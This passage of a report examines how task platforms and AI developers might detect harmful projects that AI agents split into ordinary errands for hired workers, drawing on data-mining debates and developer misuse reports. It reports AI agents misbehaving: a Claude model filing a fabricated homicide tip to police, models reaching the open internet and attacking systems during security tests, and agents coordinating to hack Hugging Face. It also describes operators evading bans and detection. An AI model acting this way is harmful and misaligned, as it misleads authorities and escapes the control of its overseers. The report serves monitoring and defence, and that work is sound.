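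A vague report from a worker is a much weaker starting point. If workers report 1% of harmful tasks and one in 10,000 harmless ones, the platforms will receive 100 reports a day about harmless tasks and one every ten days about a harmful task. Staff would need a specific detail, such as an odd instruction about where to leave a box, to know which report to investigate.

### The dispute over rare events

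Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper made a similar argument about terrorism in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They supported following links from known suspects but opposed searching everyone's records for patterns that might predict an attack. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government.

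They expected pattern searches to fail partly because there are too few terrorist attacks to learn from. Companies that detect card fraud have thousands of known cases a year, while major terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another. Searching for anything unusual doesn't solve this problem, because most people are unusual in some way and terrorists can try to act normally.

The other reason was false positives. If a test with 99% accuracy were used on 300 million Americans to find the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001, it would wrongly flag about three million people.

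Jonas and Harper thought ordinary investigation could have done better. US authorities already suspected two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Several hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers or payment cards, and one booked his flight with another's frequent flyer number. Investigators who found the two suspects could have followed these details to others. But the FBI treated the search for al-Mihdhar as routine and gave it to one agent, who had 30 days to open a case, and the attacks happened before that deadline.

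The paper also describes a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, made after the attacks. Asher's software selected people partly by religion and ethnicity and eventually produced 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper consider this a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who the attackers were.

The list looks better when compared with chance. Hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on it as in the US population, and investigators can check 1,200 people. But hindsight probably explains much of this success, and a list made before the attacks might have contained no hijackers.

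Kim Taipale, who ran a research center on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper a month later in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He objected that their arithmetic assumed a single test and serious consequences for everyone it flagged. Real systems work in stages. A broad test selects a group, and more careful tests examine only that group. When investigators confirm a case, they can follow its links to people the earlier stages missed.

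Using two stages would help a great deal in the hypothetical campaign. The screening rules flag about 4,000 harmless tasks and, on the generous assumption above, all ten harmful ones. Suppose a second test, based on account details, clears 99% of the harmless tasks and keeps eight of the harmful ones. Staff would then have 48 files to read, eight of them harmful, for a precision of 17%. This works only if the second test uses new information, because a test that relies on the same feature as the screening rules will clear far fewer harmless tasks.

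Taipale also argued that following links and searching for patterns are hard to separate. Someone who shares a frequent flyer number with a suspect deserves investigation, but finding such people may require checking everyone's numbers for shared use. The two sides may disagree less than it seems. In an earlier blog post that Taipale quoted, one of the paper's authors called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of many existing suspects to pursue first.

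Abbott Analytics (2010) quotes a data miner at the US National Security Agency who made the same case more bluntly. They expected to be wrong 99% of the time but considered that far better than guessing at random.

Being wrong 99% of the time also harms the people flagged. Harper (2007) warned in testimony that pattern searches would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation for lawful behavior. How serious the harm is depends on what follows a flag. A message asking what forty folding chairs are for is a small nuisance, but a suspended account could cost someone a week's income. Taipale agreed that a match should lead only to further screening, never to an automatic penalty.

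Taipale seems right that low precision at the first stage doesn't make a search useless, but is less convincing about the shortage of examples. Taipale proposes learning from activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft, buying weapons and running front businesses. Many of these are crimes or at least suspicious, whereas renting a van is neither. An orchestrator who uses stolen identities might leave this kind of evidence, but the 40 tasks on their own would not. For such a campaign, starting from a known lead is probably better, and staged tests could help staff decide which leads to follow.

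### What an AI developer can see

Each platform in the example has records of eight tasks, but the company that runs the agent's AI model may have records of all 40. If the agent uses a model on the developer's servers, the logs can contain the goal, the plan and the text of every post under one account. They may also contain the purpose of the campaign, which the platforms lack, though a user can lie about it.

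OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has a good example of such a link. A ChatGPT user connected to Rybar, a Russian media network, generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each under a different account. None of the accounts declared a connection to Rybar, but OpenAI could link them to each other through the prompt. The match doesn't prove that one person controlled all six, because OpenAI could not confirm how the text had reached the accounts.

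Another case in the same report comes closer to a complete plan. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help with the six-part plan, which included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents.

About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI used the hashtags in the report to find matching posts on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The refusal had not stopped the campaign, and OpenAI learned of its launch only because the user came back. OpenAI eventually banned the account.

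Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a deception that combined AI with hired people. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play over 4,700 invented people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 users chatted with these personas. The studio also recruited gig workers for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls, and mixed the workers' profiles with the fake ones.

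Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange." The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled. A platform has the same difficulty with a task check. The studio had also divided the work among AI companies, using Claude to hold the conversations, another model to suggest replies for the gig workers to send, and a third to edit profile pictures.

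Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to the studio, including many throwaway organizations, and shared its findings with other AI developers, Apple and Google. In the hypothetical campaign, the five task platforms would need a similar warning. An AI developer could send them the text of the posts, and each platform could search for the eight posts it hosted.

AI developers can also link accounts on a large scale. Anthropic attributed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which it accuses of training its own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic says it tries to trace such accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning them one at a time. But this campaign was unusually conspicuous because, at its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, or about 850 each. An orchestrator could plan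 40 errands in a single conversation, which would be harder to notice.

Developers can find rare events too, if they know what to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which models had reached the open internet during security tests. The search found four, or about one per 120 million transcripts. A plan for 40 lawful errands is harder to define in a search than an attack on a real company's website.

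### When the logs are incomplete

Several people can use the same account at an AI company. Anthropic found an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated people. Software that treated everything in the account's logs as one plan could combine one person's travel arrangements with another's delivery orders.

The person using the model may not know the whole plan either. Anthropic mentions the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If a worker asks an AI model for help with one part of a divided project, the developer's logs will contain only that part.

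Bans may not last long. After Anthropic banned one operator's accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also bans suspicious users who fail its identity checks. Some services keep no record of their customers' conversations, which protects confidential work but leaves investigators with little to read.

An AI company has no logs when the orchestrator runs a model on its own hardware. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and use it without sending requests to the developer. According to OpenAI, the Chinese operation against Takaichi and other critics was part of a wider program that used locally installed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI knew about these models only because the user mentioned them to ChatGPT. Planning 40 ordinary errands doesn't require the most capable model, so a local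 one would probably be enough. The platforms would then have to rely on their own records.

### A false tip and an 81-day delay

Complete logs help only if someone reads them in time. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

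The website's spam filter caught the tip, and it never reached investigators. bdnews24.com's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, gives the dates of what followed:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it and stops the automated testing | 72 |
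| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and they then found it in the website's records. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

The spam filter needed no information about AI agents to work. But it put the tip where nobody would look, so the police had no lead to send back to Anthropic. A marketplace could have the same problem if it automatically removed a suspicious task and never checked what else the requester had posted.

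Anthropic was unusually well placed to notice, because it was running the test itself and had no outside customer's privacy to consider. But the tip did no serious harm and nobody complained, so there was little to prompt a search. One case can't establish how long AI developers usually take to notice.

A similar delay would be far too long for the hypothetical campaign. If its first task had appeared on July 18, its last would have appeared on August 6, more than seven weeks before Anthropic found the tip. A warning after five days would leave 30 tasks to come, and one after 15 days would leave ten. A warning after the last task could only help the police find the people responsible.

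### No published test of the whole problem

There appears to be no published audit or red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker) that measures how well task platforms detect coordinated jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* outlines but does not test four attack scenarios, including an identity fraud in which two workers do separate parts and never meet.

Recent incidents at AI companies can't replace such a test. Claude models attacked real systems during security tests, but Anthropic found that each incident involved a single instance that never tried to coordinate with other agents. According to bdnews24.com, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents did communicate with one another and hack the AI platform Hugging Face, but they were attacking a computer system rather than dividing a project among hired workers.

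A platform could test its link checks harmlessly by posting the 40 tasks for an actual party, paying the workers normally and not warning the staff who do the checks. It could measure how many tasks the staff linked, how long the linking took and how many unrelated projects they flagged. Twenty such trials would need 800 tasks and cost about $20,000 in pay at RentAHuman's median of $25. If staff detected ten of the 20 projects, the estimated recall would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 73%.

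Using old records would be cheaper. A platform could take house moves that customers had each arranged through one account, hide the account numbers and see whether its software grouped the right tasks together. This would test only whether the software could link related tasks, not whether anyone could recognize a harmful project.
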